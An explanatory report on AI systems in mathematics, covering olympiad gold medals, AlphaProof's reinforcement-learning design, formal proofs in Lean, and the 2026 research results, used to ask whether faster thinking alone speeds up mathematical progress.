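# AI in mathematics, from olympiad medals to research results, as evidence on progress by thought alone

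## The question, and the terms needed to follow it

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries try to solve six hard problems. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. AI systems had achieved much less on the unsolved problems that professional mathematicians work on. A result is called autonomous if the AI system produced the mathematical argument without human steering after someone had stated the problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists only modest autonomous results in the months after the contest, among them solutions to a few minor open problems and a paper in arithmetic geometry. The first autonomous result that experts valued in its own right came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved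 a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane.

That date rests on expert opinion. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a checked version of the proof and a comment from each of the nine mathematicians involved. Daniel Litt called the proof the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself", though he added that the subject was far from his own. The Fields medallist W. T. Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, and thought that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard. Other mathematicians might pick a slightly different month, so the gap of ten months is approximate.

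Ten months is short by human standards. A teenage gold medallist who goes into research usually needs a degree and most of a doctorate before producing anything of note. The gap is still puzzling, because AI systems were already familiar with more of the mathematical literature than any one person, and a mathematician with a good idea can start on the proof immediately, without waiting for experiments. A drug trial, by contrast, takes as long as the patients take to recover or relapse, however quickly someone analyses the data.

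This makes mathematics a test of what this report calls thought-bound acceleration, in which faster or cheaper thinking is enough to speed up progress in a field whose main input is thinking. If this happens in any field, it should happen early in mathematics. If an obstacle that more thinking could not remove held back research even there, the same obstacle may exist in other fields that need no experiments. OpenAI (2026) was optimistic when it announced the May result, and suggested that a model able to sustain a long argument would be useful in biology, physics and medicine, and most of all in AI research. But the company was describing its own product, and one disproof in geometry is not enough evidence for so broad a claim.

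### What mathematics needs besides thought

Mathematics requires computation as well as thought, and some proofs need more computation than anyone could do by hand. The standard example is the 1976 proof that four colours suffice for any map. People reduced the problem to a finite list of configurations, and a computer checked them. When an AI model works on a proof, its thinking is itself computation. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses while working on a problem, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A laboratory can increase it by letting the model work longer or by running many copies. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that companies like OpenAI were spending millions of dollars' worth of computing and energy on their proofs.

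Somebody also has to choose the problems. Litt observes that human mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity and try to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous AI results had come from running systems on long lists of problems and solving some of them. His own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, has so few specialists that arguably every problem gets too little attention. That makes it nearly a thought-bound field, although Litt also says that a clever argument seldom solves its well-known problems, which more often require new theory.

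When AI systems work through lists of problems, their failures are easy to overlook. The useful figure is the success rate, meaning the number of problems solved divided by the number attempted, including unannounced failures. The Fields medallist Terence Tao complains in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that this figure is often missing. He writes that most of the public evidence consists of announced successes, and that the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help frequently go undisclosed.

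Tao mainly discusses what happens after a person or an AI finds a proof. Mathematicians have to verify it and explain it clearly. Then others have to digest it and use it in their own work, and eventually somebody has to rebuild it into the standard theory that students learn. He expects proofs to pile up at every later stage if AI speeds up only the finding of them. He also regards acceptance by other mathematicians as a slow, human process that authors and their tools cannot optimize by themselves. Tao quotes a 1994 essay by the geometer William Thurston for the view that mathematics succeeds when it helps people think more clearly, not when it fills a quota of theorems. AI might help at the later stages too, so the argument does not rule out thought-bound acceleration. It does mean that the number of new proofs can rise steeply while mathematics, in Thurston's sense, advances much more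 slowly.

### An olympiad problem and a research problem

Olympiad contestants are under twenty and not yet at university. On each of two consecutive days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems. They may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. Each of the six problems is worth a whole number of points from zero to seven, with credit for partial progress, so the maximum score is 42. According to the IMO, about half the contestants win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so the score needed for gold changes from year to year.

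Problem 4 of the 2024 contest is a fair example. It concerns a triangle ABC with AB < AC < BC. Let I be the centre of its inscribed circle, and let K and L be the midpoints of AC and AB. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. Besides AC itself, one other line parallel to AC touches the inscribed circle, and it meets BC at X. The corresponding line parallel to AB meets BC at Y. The task is to prove that the angles KIL and XPY add up to 180 degrees. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives a solution found by a program. The key step is to add a point E on the line BI so that the angle AEB is a right angle. This creates several pairs of similar triangles, from which the result follows.

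The research problem that the OpenAI model settled in May 2026 is to find the largest number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and four points forming two unit equilateral triangles with a common side give five. Points spaced one unit apart give n − 1 pairs on a line and about 2n in a square grid. Erdős raised the question in 1946 and conjectured that the maximum never exceeds n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, the maximum would grow only a little faster than n.

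A contestant facing Problem 4 knows that a solution exists, because under the IMO's *Regulations* countries submit their problems together with solutions. The contestant also knows from the problem's wording what is true. Mathematicians working on Erdős's problem had no such guarantee, and Erdős himself wrongly believed the conjecture was true. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine mathematicians, thinks it likely that most of the human effort over the decades went into trying to prove it.

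Olympiad solutions also tend to be short, and the rules limit the problems to pre-university mathematics. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a test of 25 research-level problems, describes contest problems as often solvable with one key insight and fairly elementary tools, and its own as requiring weeks of sustained reasoning and specialist knowledge. But research arguments can also be short. Victor Wang, writing in Alon and colleagues, points out that the whole argument against Erdős's conjecture fits into a few pages. However, those pages assume a graduate course in algebraic number theory, which has no obvious bearing on points in a plane, and nobody could have known in advance that a few pages would be enough.

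The contest also has a time limit, which research does not. Contestants get an average of ninety minutes per problem, and they all stop at the same time. Erdős's question stayed open for eighty years, and each person who tried it had to decide when to give up without knowing how far off the answer was.

Olympiad solutions and research proofs differ just as much in how they are checked. Before anyone grades an olympiad script, a Jury of team leaders approves a marking scheme for every problem. Coordinators then agree each score with the contestant's own leader, and disputes can go to the Jury. A new research proof has no marking scheme because nobody has seen the argument before. Referees have to work out for themselves whether each step holds, and sometimes they fail. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning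 with extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify it as a whole.

### Proofs for readers and proofs for machines

Hales responded by looking for a way to check the proof by computer. He had submitted a natural-language proof, which is written in ordinary mathematical prose and which people or models must read to judge. Here is a very small one, showing that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is a whole number added to itself, so two even numbers have the form r + r and s + s. Their sum is (r + s) + (r + s), which is also a whole number added to itself, and therefore even.

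A formal proof is code that a program checks step by step. Most of the recent AI work uses Lean, a language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013. In Lean the same theorem takes two lines:

```
theorem sum_even (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) :=
  hm.add hn
```

The first line is the statement that m + n is even for any integers m and n, given the assumptions hm (m is even) and hn (n is even). The second line is the proof, which is short because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contains the definition of `Even` and, under the name `Even.add`, the argument about r and s. Liu notes that volunteers have extended Mathlib to cover much of an undergraduate degree and a good deal of graduate mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks each step, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. Sundararajan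 cautions that a bug in the kernel could let bad reasoning through.

Formalizing a proof used to take a great deal of human labour. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture took about twenty work-years to formalize and produced around 500,000 lines of code. Autoformalization, in which a model translates ordinary mathematical text into a language such as Lean, has reduced that labour. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude had translated a simplified version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days. Running time is not directly comparable with human work-years, and the Lean proof is far longer than the Kepler one, but Hales now calls autoformalization a practical reality.

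The kernel cannot check whether the first line of a theorem means what people think it means. If someone had typed m + m by mistake where the example has m + n, Lean would also accept a proof of that theorem, which would be true but useless. The library's conventions can cause subtler errors. Mathlib gives 1/0 the value 0 so that every division has a value, and a carelessly written theorem can therefore hold for a reason nobody intended. In the statement check, a person confirms that the theorem proved in Lean is the one people meant. This takes seconds for the theorem about even numbers, but for a research theorem the checker has to follow each definition down to its parts.

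Checking a proof can stay manageable even when the proof is enormous. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, and released about seventeen million lines of Lean. The next day, before anyone could have read all the code, the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the Mathlib library, certified that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, according to Hadari and Koberda's *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026). This gave mathematicians public grounds for accepting the theorem, but Hadari and Koberda treat understanding why the argument works as a separate achievement.

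Automatic checking can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning (RL), where a system tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever earned reward. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes a case from graph theory, the study of networks. The program adds or deletes links in a network, and its reward grows with the amount by which the network violates a conjectured inequality. Any network that violates the inequality is a counterexample. Lean offers a simpler signal, because it either accepts a proof or rejects it. A person or another model has to grade natural-language proofs, and Google DeepMind warns that models working in prose can produce plausible but wrong steps.

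### Four explanations of the delay

The horizon of a task is the length of connected work it requires, which can be measured by the time a skilled human would need, the time a model runs or the length of the argument.

The first explanation, missing ideas, is that research calls for new concepts or unexpected connections, which the systems that won medals in 2025 could not yet produce. The second, long horizons, is that the systems could manage the individual steps but could not keep an argument together over the weeks that research may take. The third, absent feedback, is that contest problems come with solutions and marking schemes that can guide training, while open problems have neither. The fourth, time lags, is that the systems already had the ability, or nearly had it, and the months were spent training new models, trying them on open problems and getting experts to check the results.

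## AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad

Two Google DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored a combined 28 of 42 points on the problems of the July 2024 IMO, one point short of gold. Other systems reached gold a year later, and research results followed, so this score no longer shows the most AI can do in mathematics. AlphaProof still matters for the question of thought-bound acceleration because it learned under unusually good conditions, with Lean checking every proof it found and Google DeepMind supplying an enormous amount of computation. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system in enough detail to see how much those two advantages helped.

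### Proof as a game

The design comes from AlphaZero, an earlier program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. In AlphaProof, a proof state takes the place of the position on the board. It lists the facts available so far and the goals that still need a proof. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes the proof state. Here is a Lean proof with three tactics, showing that if P and Q are both true, then so are Q and P:

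```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The first tactic, `constructor`, splits the goal into two subgoals, Q and P. Each `exact` then proves one subgoal with one half of the assumption h. If a tactic is invalid in the current state, Lean returns an error and AlphaProof discards the tactic.

A neural network with 3 billion parameters suggests the tactics. It reads the proof state as text and produces a few tactics worth trying, along with an estimate of how many more the proof needs. A search program uses both to build a tree of partial proofs. Starting from the theorem, it follows a promising branch down to a state it has not explored. The network suggests six tactics there, Lean runs them, and the program drops the ones that fail and merges any that lead to the same state. The estimate for the new state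 then updates the estimates for the states above it. At each fork on the way down, the search picks the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Q(a) estimates how close the proof is to completion. It equals 0.99^(d−1), where d is the estimated number of tactics still needed, including a itself. If a would finish the proof, Q(a) is 1, and if a hundred more tactics would be needed after a, it is about 0.37. The second term encourages exploration. It increases with p(a), which measures how strongly the network favours a, and decreases with n(a), the number of times the search has already tried a. N is the total number of tries for all the tactics at that fork, and c sets how much exploration matters. AlphaProof keeps the whole tree until it finds a proof or uses up its budget. It can do this because it has no opponent, whereas a chess program has to commit to a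 move before its opponent replies.

During training, AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, which favours short proofs. The return from a proof state is normally the sum of the remaining rewards, but when a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, the return is the minimum over the subgoals, so only the longest branch counts. The proof above therefore scores −2, although it contains three tactics. Hubert and colleagues chose the minimum because it encourages splits into subgoals of similar difficulty. Suppose one split leaves subgoals that need three and ten tactics, and another leaves subgoals that need six and seven. A sum would score both at −13. The minimum gives −10 for the first and −7 for the second, so training favours the second.

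### Eighty million problems without solutions

The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps that people had written for Mathlib. To go beyond imitation, it needed problems to practise on, and people had written far too few in Lean. Google DeepMind adapted its language model Gemini for autoformalization and used it to translate about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many translations of each problem.

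Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 representative IMO problems, the translation system was right on a single attempt 60% of the time overall, but only a third of the time in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. But a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical problem, so AlphaProof could practise by trying to prove or disprove it.

None of these statements had to come with a solution, which bears on whether a lack of feedback explains the delay in research. A scheduling program assigned the statements and chose at random whether AlphaProof would attempt a proof or a disproof. It prioritized new statements and those that AlphaProof had solved on only some attempts. The network then trained only on the proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted.

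This main phase of RL used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 TPUs (chips Google designed for AI) running for 20 days. Producing the 80 million statements used about another 100,000 TPU-days.

### How much the extra computation helped

Google DeepMind could also use more inference compute on a problem after the main training, most simply by letting the search run longer. For the hardest problems it used test-time RL, in which AlphaProof goes back into training on a single problem. Gemini writes variants of the target, such as simpler cases, generalizations and intermediate results that might help, and other code makes small mechanical changes to the target's assumptions or conclusion. The most promising variants are used to generate more, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then practises on the variants and the target together until it proves the target or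 reaches its compute limit. Hubert and colleagues compare this to the mathematician George Pólya's advice to approach a hard problem through related, often easier ones.

Hubert and colleagues measured the effect on 258 past IMO problems, leaving out geometry. The table combines their overall results with the breakdown by subject in their supplement. The compute figures are averages per problem and exclude the main training.

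| Inference compute per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 33.2% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 43.7% |
| Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 53.9% |
| Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 58.3% |

Searching 360 times as long solved another 10.5% of the problems. Test-time RL used a further thousand times the compute and solved another 14.6%. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raised the success rate by four or five percentage points on average. On problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, the rate rose from 27.9% with the shortest search to 56.1% with the most test-time RL.

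This is thought-bound acceleration on a small scale, since the additional solutions required only more computation. They required a lot of it, though, and the benefit depended heavily on the subject. AlphaProof still failed on about four out of five combinatorics problems after a 360,000-fold increase in computation. Poor training material may be part of the reason, because the translation system also performed worst in combinatorics.

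A longer search could not make up for missing training either. The fully trained network solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 passes through the search tree. Earlier versions of the network could not reach that level even with vastly more search. If the same is true of research, running an existing model for longer may achieve much less than training a better one.

### Four problems out of six

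Google DeepMind stopped the main training before the contest problems were released. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. In a side experiment, the automatic translation system also successfully translated three of them, including the hardest. Because of the hand translation, AlphaProof did not have to interpret the original wording, but the judges mainly wanted to know whether it could solve the formal version.

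Four of the five problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each, and AlphaProof tried to refute the wrong ones in searches of up to ten minutes per candidate. It eliminated 99% of them for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. It then proved the right answer to all three, after two to three days of test-time RL on each. Gowers and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the contest problems, gave the proofs full marks.

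AlphaProof therefore earned 21 of the 28 points. AlphaGeometry 2 earned the other seven by solving Problem 4, the triangle problem, 19 seconds after receiving a formal version. This was the one problem that Google DeepMind reported solving within minutes, while the others took up to three days. AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model, which suggests extra points and lines, with a program that works out what follows from them. It could solve 83% of the IMO geometry problems of the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor. Google DeepMind needed a separate system for geometry because Mathlib lacked some basic notions of olympiad geometry, including the inscribed circle, so many geometry problems could not be stated in a form AlphaProof could use.

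The comparison with a silver medallist is generous in one respect, because AlphaProof had more time than the students. In *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), an online discussion among Lean users, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard joked that the students would also have solved far more problems with three days for each. Running time alone doesn't show how much computation the system used, because 50 TPU-days can mean a single day on 50 chips.

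Only five of the 609 contestants solved Problem 6. It is about functions f that take each rational number to a rational number. As Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, states the condition, for every x and y at least one of these must hold:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y  or  f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

The question is how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take, at most, as r varies. The answer is two. One function that reaches this maximum is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. Its sum is 0 if r is a whole number and −2 otherwise. The most obvious functions that satisfy the condition, f(x) = x and f(x) = −x, misleadingly suggest that the answer is one, because their sum is always 0. A complete solution needs an example with two values and a proof that no function satisfying the condition can produce three.

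Gowers called it "very impressive" that the program could find "a non-obvious construction like this", and said it was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. Google DeepMind printed the remark without naming the problem, so he could have meant an example like the one above or the extra point that AlphaGeometry 2 added in Problem 4.

The two problems that neither system solved were in combinatorics. In one of them, Problem 5, a player called Turbo tries to cross a grid containing hidden monsters. Each time he meets one he has to start again, but he remembers where it was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that is always enough. The problem is easy to explain in words, but a Lean version has to define an attempt, what Turbo knows at each stage and what counts as a strategy. The experts spent the first day trying to write a Lean version, without success.

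### Why this did not carry over to research

Buzzard doubted that AlphaProof was ready for research. He noted that olympiad problems involve narrower techniques and shorter horizons, and that Lean could not yet express even the statements of the interesting conjectures in his own field. Lean cannot check proofs of statements it cannot express, so its perfect feedback is no help there. Hubert and colleagues concede much of this. They write that competition problems stay within a fixed library of known concepts, whereas research has to keep adding new ones. They also leave open how an AI system could learn mathematical taste.

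Even the formal contest problems avoided part of this difficulty. According to *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, a guide to writing olympiad problems in Lean, the 2024 versions wrote local definitions as assumptions of a single theorem. An AI tool for everyday mathematics would probably have to work with separate definitions, which mathematicians use to introduce new concepts.

Kim Morrison, another participant in Wieser's thread, thought AlphaProof was closer to being useful than Buzzard did. Mathematicians working on a large problem often think of a smaller statement that would help if it were true, and then have to find out whether it is. A program that could sometimes prove such statements would save them time, even if nobody could follow its proofs. The mathematician would still supply the idea and the exact statement.

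The proofs were hard to follow. Floris van Doorn noticed that the solution to Problem 2 starts with an induction, a method for proving something about every whole number in turn, but applies it only to the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The rest of the argument takes place inside the first case. Lean accepts such detours. The reward discourages extra tactics but doesn't make each tactic easier to read.

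Myers suggested testing AI systems on unsolved problems with elementary statements. He thought that among a thousand such problems, a few probably had simple solutions that people had missed. The mathematician Will Sawin proposed using the 573 open problems then on a website devoted to Erdős's questions, and he expected most of them to be fairly easy to state in Lean. Like Tao two years later, Myers also wanted developers to report their failed attempts.

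Hubert and colleagues also say that training on AlphaProof's scale is probably beyond most academic research groups, and they list the days of computation per hard problem among the system's limitations. They leave open how well test-time RL would work outside competition mathematics. Google DeepMind returned to formal proof in May 2026, when it presented AlphaProof Nexus. Aarhus University, where one of the co-authors works, says that this system resolved long-standing open problems autonomously and that a computer verified every proof.

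## Gold at the 2025 Olympiad, in ordinary language and in Lean

At the July 2025 IMO, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ran a language model that read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary prose, without Lean. ByteDance and Harmonic stayed closer to AlphaProof's approach, producing proofs in Lean. All four systems eventually solved Problems 1 to 5 and none solved Problem 6, so the contest allows a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches.

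### Gold for prose proofs

Five complete solutions are worth 35 points, the minimum a human contestant needed for gold that year. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher, five of them with full marks.

Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown produced the OpenAI entry, having decided only a few months beforehand to try for gold. Their unreleased model worked for two sessions of 4.5 hours without the internet or any software tools, and three former IMO medallists graded its proofs. In June, Joseph Myers had pointed out in an online Lean community discussion (2025) that the IMO's marking schemes are not public. He thought that a proper comparison with human scores would need the IMO's own coordinators. The grading matters because the model would have missed gold with one point fewer. However, OpenAI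 published the proofs, and *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found no logical gaps in them.

Google DeepMind did submit its proofs to the coordinators, who marked them by the same criteria as the students' scripts. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the 35 points and said that the graders found most of the solutions easy to follow. It also notes that the IMO reviewed only the answers and did not validate the system or how Google ran it. The public therefore has only the two companies' word that their models kept to the time limit and had no human help. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* also warns that a few added words in a prompt can make a problem much easier. The coordinator would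 consider it cheating, for instance, if a prompt for Problem 4 merely contained the number 6.

Google disclosed that it had given Gemini Deep Think extra RL on theorem proving and other multi-step reasoning, provided it with a collection of high-quality solutions to other problems, and added some general hints on olympiad problems to its instructions. During the contest, the model explored several possible solutions at the same time and combined them before answering, which Google calls parallel thinking. The 4.5-hour time limit therefore did not cap the total amount of computation, which Google did not state.

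OpenAI said its model was a general reasoning system with no special training for the IMO. Hsu told Scientific American that late in the project the team increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, and that the gains were surprisingly large. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports hints that several copies of the model may have worked together. It also lists questions from the AI critic Gary Marcus that OpenAI had not answered, including how much each problem cost and what kind of data was used in training.

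Both companies relied on reinforcement learning, although Lean's kernel, which can supply the reward for formal proofs, cannot check proofs written in ordinary language. According to The Decoder, Tao had described this as an obstacle on a podcast in June, saying, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." Hsu said the team had developed a general way to grade answers that are not a single number or phrase, but she did not describe it.

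Unlike AlphaProof the year before, the models that wrote proofs in ordinary language worked from the official wording and finished within a contest session, without a proof checker. Proofs of this kind evidently did not require perfect automatic feedback. This is limited evidence against the idea that a lack of feedback explains the delay in research, because a contest problem has a known solution that a grader can compare an attempt with.

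In his announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Wei described the advance in terms of how long top humans need for each problem. Across a series of tests, that time rises from about 0.1 minutes for grade-school word problems to 1 minute, then 10, then about 100 minutes for the IMO. This is a thousandfold increase, but research questions may take a person months, and the series provides no evidence on whether the same methods would still work on problems that long.

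### Where every system failed

In Problem 6, Matilda places rectangular tiles on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares. The tiles can be any size but cannot overlap, and they must leave exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. The task is to find the smallest number of tiles she needs.

The natural guess is to leave the squares on a diagonal uncovered, but this does not give the fewest tiles. It takes 2,024 strips on each side of the diagonal, or 4,048 tiles in total. Here is the diagonal arrangement on a 4 by 4 grid, beside a better one. Each letter is one tile, and the dots are uncovered squares.

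```
6 tiles        5 tiles

. A A A        A . B B
B . C C        A C C .
B D . E        . C C D
B D F .        E E . D
```

The arrangement on the right uses one tile fewer because it leaves room for a large tile in the middle. On the full grid, the saving is much greater. The answer is 2,112, or 2025 + 2 × 45 − 3, where 45 is the square root of 2025. For the small grid, the same formula gives 4 + 2 × 2 − 3 = 5. A contestant has to discover this pattern and then prove that no other choice of uncovered squares allows fewer tiles.

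Epoch AI infers that no language model even found the answer, 2,112, since none received partial credit. OpenAI's model offered no answer, which Wei saw as progress because language models often invent one when they don't have it. Epoch AI thinks the problem demands a lot of creativity, abstraction and depth at once. Failure on such a problem doesn't show whether the models lacked the idea or couldn't carry a long argument through. It does continue a pattern from 2024, when the two problems that AlphaProof missed were also in combinatorics.

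Problem 1 was easy for people, but it gave several systems trouble. Contestants must cover a triangular array of points, n along each side, with n lines, and find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The insight is that once n is at least 4, some line must run along a whole side. Removing that line and its points leaves a smaller triangle with the same number of sunny lines, so it is enough to study n = 3. Evan Chen, the coach of the US team, explains this step in one sentence in his solution. The OpenAI and Google models needed paragraphs of algebra to justify it, and Epoch AI suspects that they lacked an equivalent of human spatial intuition and compensated by thinking longer.

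### How hard the five solved problems were

Epoch AI argues that the medals are little evidence of new abilities. Chen rates olympiad problems for difficulty, and he rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and Problem 6 at 50. In May, Gemini Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. The hardest problem AlphaProof solved to earn silver in 2024 was rated 40, so gold in 2025 required nothing as hard. Epoch AI does credit the new models with greater reliability, because they got five proofs completely right with only one submission per problem.

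The best evidence for this comes from the solutions to Problem 3, the hardest of the five. It concerns functions f from the positive whole numbers to themselves such that, for all a and b,

f(a) divides b^a − f(b)^f(a)

The task is to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) ≤ cn always holds, and the answer is 4. A contestant can make good progress by trying obvious values. Setting a and b both equal to n shows that f(n) divides n^n, and considering prime numbers then reveals most of the remaining structure. Both prose models and Chen took this approach.

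The ratings are weaker evidence, because they express one expert's view of what people find hard, and several AI systems struggled with Problem 1, which had the lowest rating. Even so, Epoch AI's interpretation helps explain the ten months between gold and the first important research result. If the medals mainly reflected reliable work on problems that standard methods can solve, the models still had to improve on problems that require an unusual idea.

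### Lemmas by the thousand

ByteDance had an official invitation to the contest and a deadline of 18 July. Human experts translated the problems into Lean. ByteDance's systems solved four of the six problems (2 to 5) by the deadline and finished Problem 1 afterwards. *Seed-Prover* (2025), ByteDance's report, separates the late proof from the other four in its results, but its abstract counts all five together. Harmonic's report credits ByteDance with a gold-medal score, which is true only if the late proof counts.

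Unlike AlphaProof, Seed-Prover writes an entire Lean proof at once, then revises it using the error messages. Before attempting the main theorem, it also has to state and prove some lemmas, smaller theorems that can help prove the main one. Lean checks each lemma separately, and the accepted ones go into a pool for later attempts, so even a failed attempt can contribute useful lemmas.

ByteDance ran Seed-Prover at three levels of effort. The light setting revises each proof up to 16 times, which takes an hour or two. For one problem from the 2022 IMO, this took the equivalent of at most 256 complete proofs, whereas the model needed 8,192 without revision. The medium setting also gives difficult lemmas their own rounds of revision, which was enough to solve Problem 5.

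The heavy setting, which Problems 1, 3 and 4 required, begins with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem. If the problem concerns an unknown function, one conjecture might be that the function is periodic or never takes the same value twice. Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove each conjecture and proposes more as it goes. After days of running, it has several thousand proven lemmas and uses a few hundred of the most promising in the final attempt. The most valuable lemmas are often those it rarely manages to prove. This method uses computation to find useful ideas without anyone having to know in advance which conjectures will matter.

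### Planning in prose, proving in Lean

Harmonic announced on 28 July that its system, Aristotle, had solved Problems 1 to 5. *Aristotle* (2025), the company's report, describes how the system combines the two routes. A language model writes a proof in ordinary prose and breaks it into lemmas with very short proofs. It then translates the lemma statements into Lean and corrects any that produce errors. A search program tries to prove the lemmas, and if the main theorem remains unproven, the language model revises the plan based on which lemmas were proved.

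Aristotle's search resembles AlphaProof's, but its model has more than 200 billion parameters, compared with AlphaProof's 3 billion. When a tactic leaves several goals, the search tries the hardest-looking one first, because the tactic is useless unless every goal has a proof. Harmonic also retrained the model during the contest on its own attempts at each problem. People translated the six problem statements into Lean, but Aristotle formalized all the lemmas.

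On Problem 4, Lean exposed an error in Aristotle's prose draft that a hurried reader might have missed. The problem is about infinite sequences in which each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term. Aristotle argued in the draft that once such a sequence started to fall, it would be strictly decreasing and would therefore eventually become constant, which is a contradiction because a strictly decreasing sequence never repeats a value. It had confused a sequence that always falls with one that can also stay level. After Lean rejected the step, Aristotle repaired it and kept the main idea.

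Lean had a larger effect on the proof of Problem 1. The fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle is obvious from a drawing but tedious to prove formally. Aristotle avoided relying on this fact by using an algebraic argument about permutations that leave nothing in its original place. Its approach was unlike most human proofs Harmonic had seen.

Both companies gave the geometry problem to a separate program, as Google DeepMind had in 2024. ByteDance's Seed-Geometry works much like AlphaGeometry 2, and its training material included 230 million geometry problems that ByteDance had generated by program. Seed-Geometry solved Problem 2 within two seconds of receiving a formal version from a human. Harmonic's program, Yuclid, turns many geometric facts into equations and solves them together. For instance, it can test whether the lines AB and CD are perpendicular by checking whether

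AC² + BD² = AD² + BC²

Such equations let Yuclid use routine algebra in place of geometric insight. On a set of 30 older olympiad problems, it solved 17 without adding any extra points and exhausted its options on the other 13. The whole set took about 0.4 seconds on a single processor core.

### How the two routes compare

| | OpenAI | Gemini Deep Think | ByteDance | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
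| Starting point | Official wording | Official wording | Human translation | Human translation |
| Problems solved | 5 | 5 | 4 by the deadline, 5 later | 5 |
| Time | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Seconds for geometry, up to days for others | Not stated in the main report |
| Who or what checked the proofs | Three former medallists | IMO coordinators | Lean and a geometry program | Lean and a geometry program |

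The systems that worked in ordinary language were faster on everything except geometry, and they didn't need the problems translated into Lean. The Lean systems also relied on ordinary language more than the table suggests. When a problem asked for an unknown answer, both companies had a language model propose candidates before anyone wrote the formal statement, and Aristotle's plans began as ordinary mathematical text.

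Once the problem was stated correctly in Lean, a Lean proof was more reliable than a prose proof and did not need expert markers. *Aristotle* argues that checking a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard as writing one. Checking took little work for five olympiad solutions, but it could become a serious burden for a long research proof with few qualified readers.

Ordinary language and Lean also differ in what they can express. Prose can cover anything mathematicians write about. Seed-Prover, which works in Lean, had particular difficulty with combinatorics, where problems often introduce their own concepts. It proved 72 of 85 past IMO problems in algebra but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics, and 30 of 100 on a separate combinatorics test. Lean was less restrictive elsewhere. Aristotle proved several theorems missing from Mathlib, and when Harmonic ran it on chapters of a textbook Tao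 had written in Lean, it found four exercises that were false as stated.

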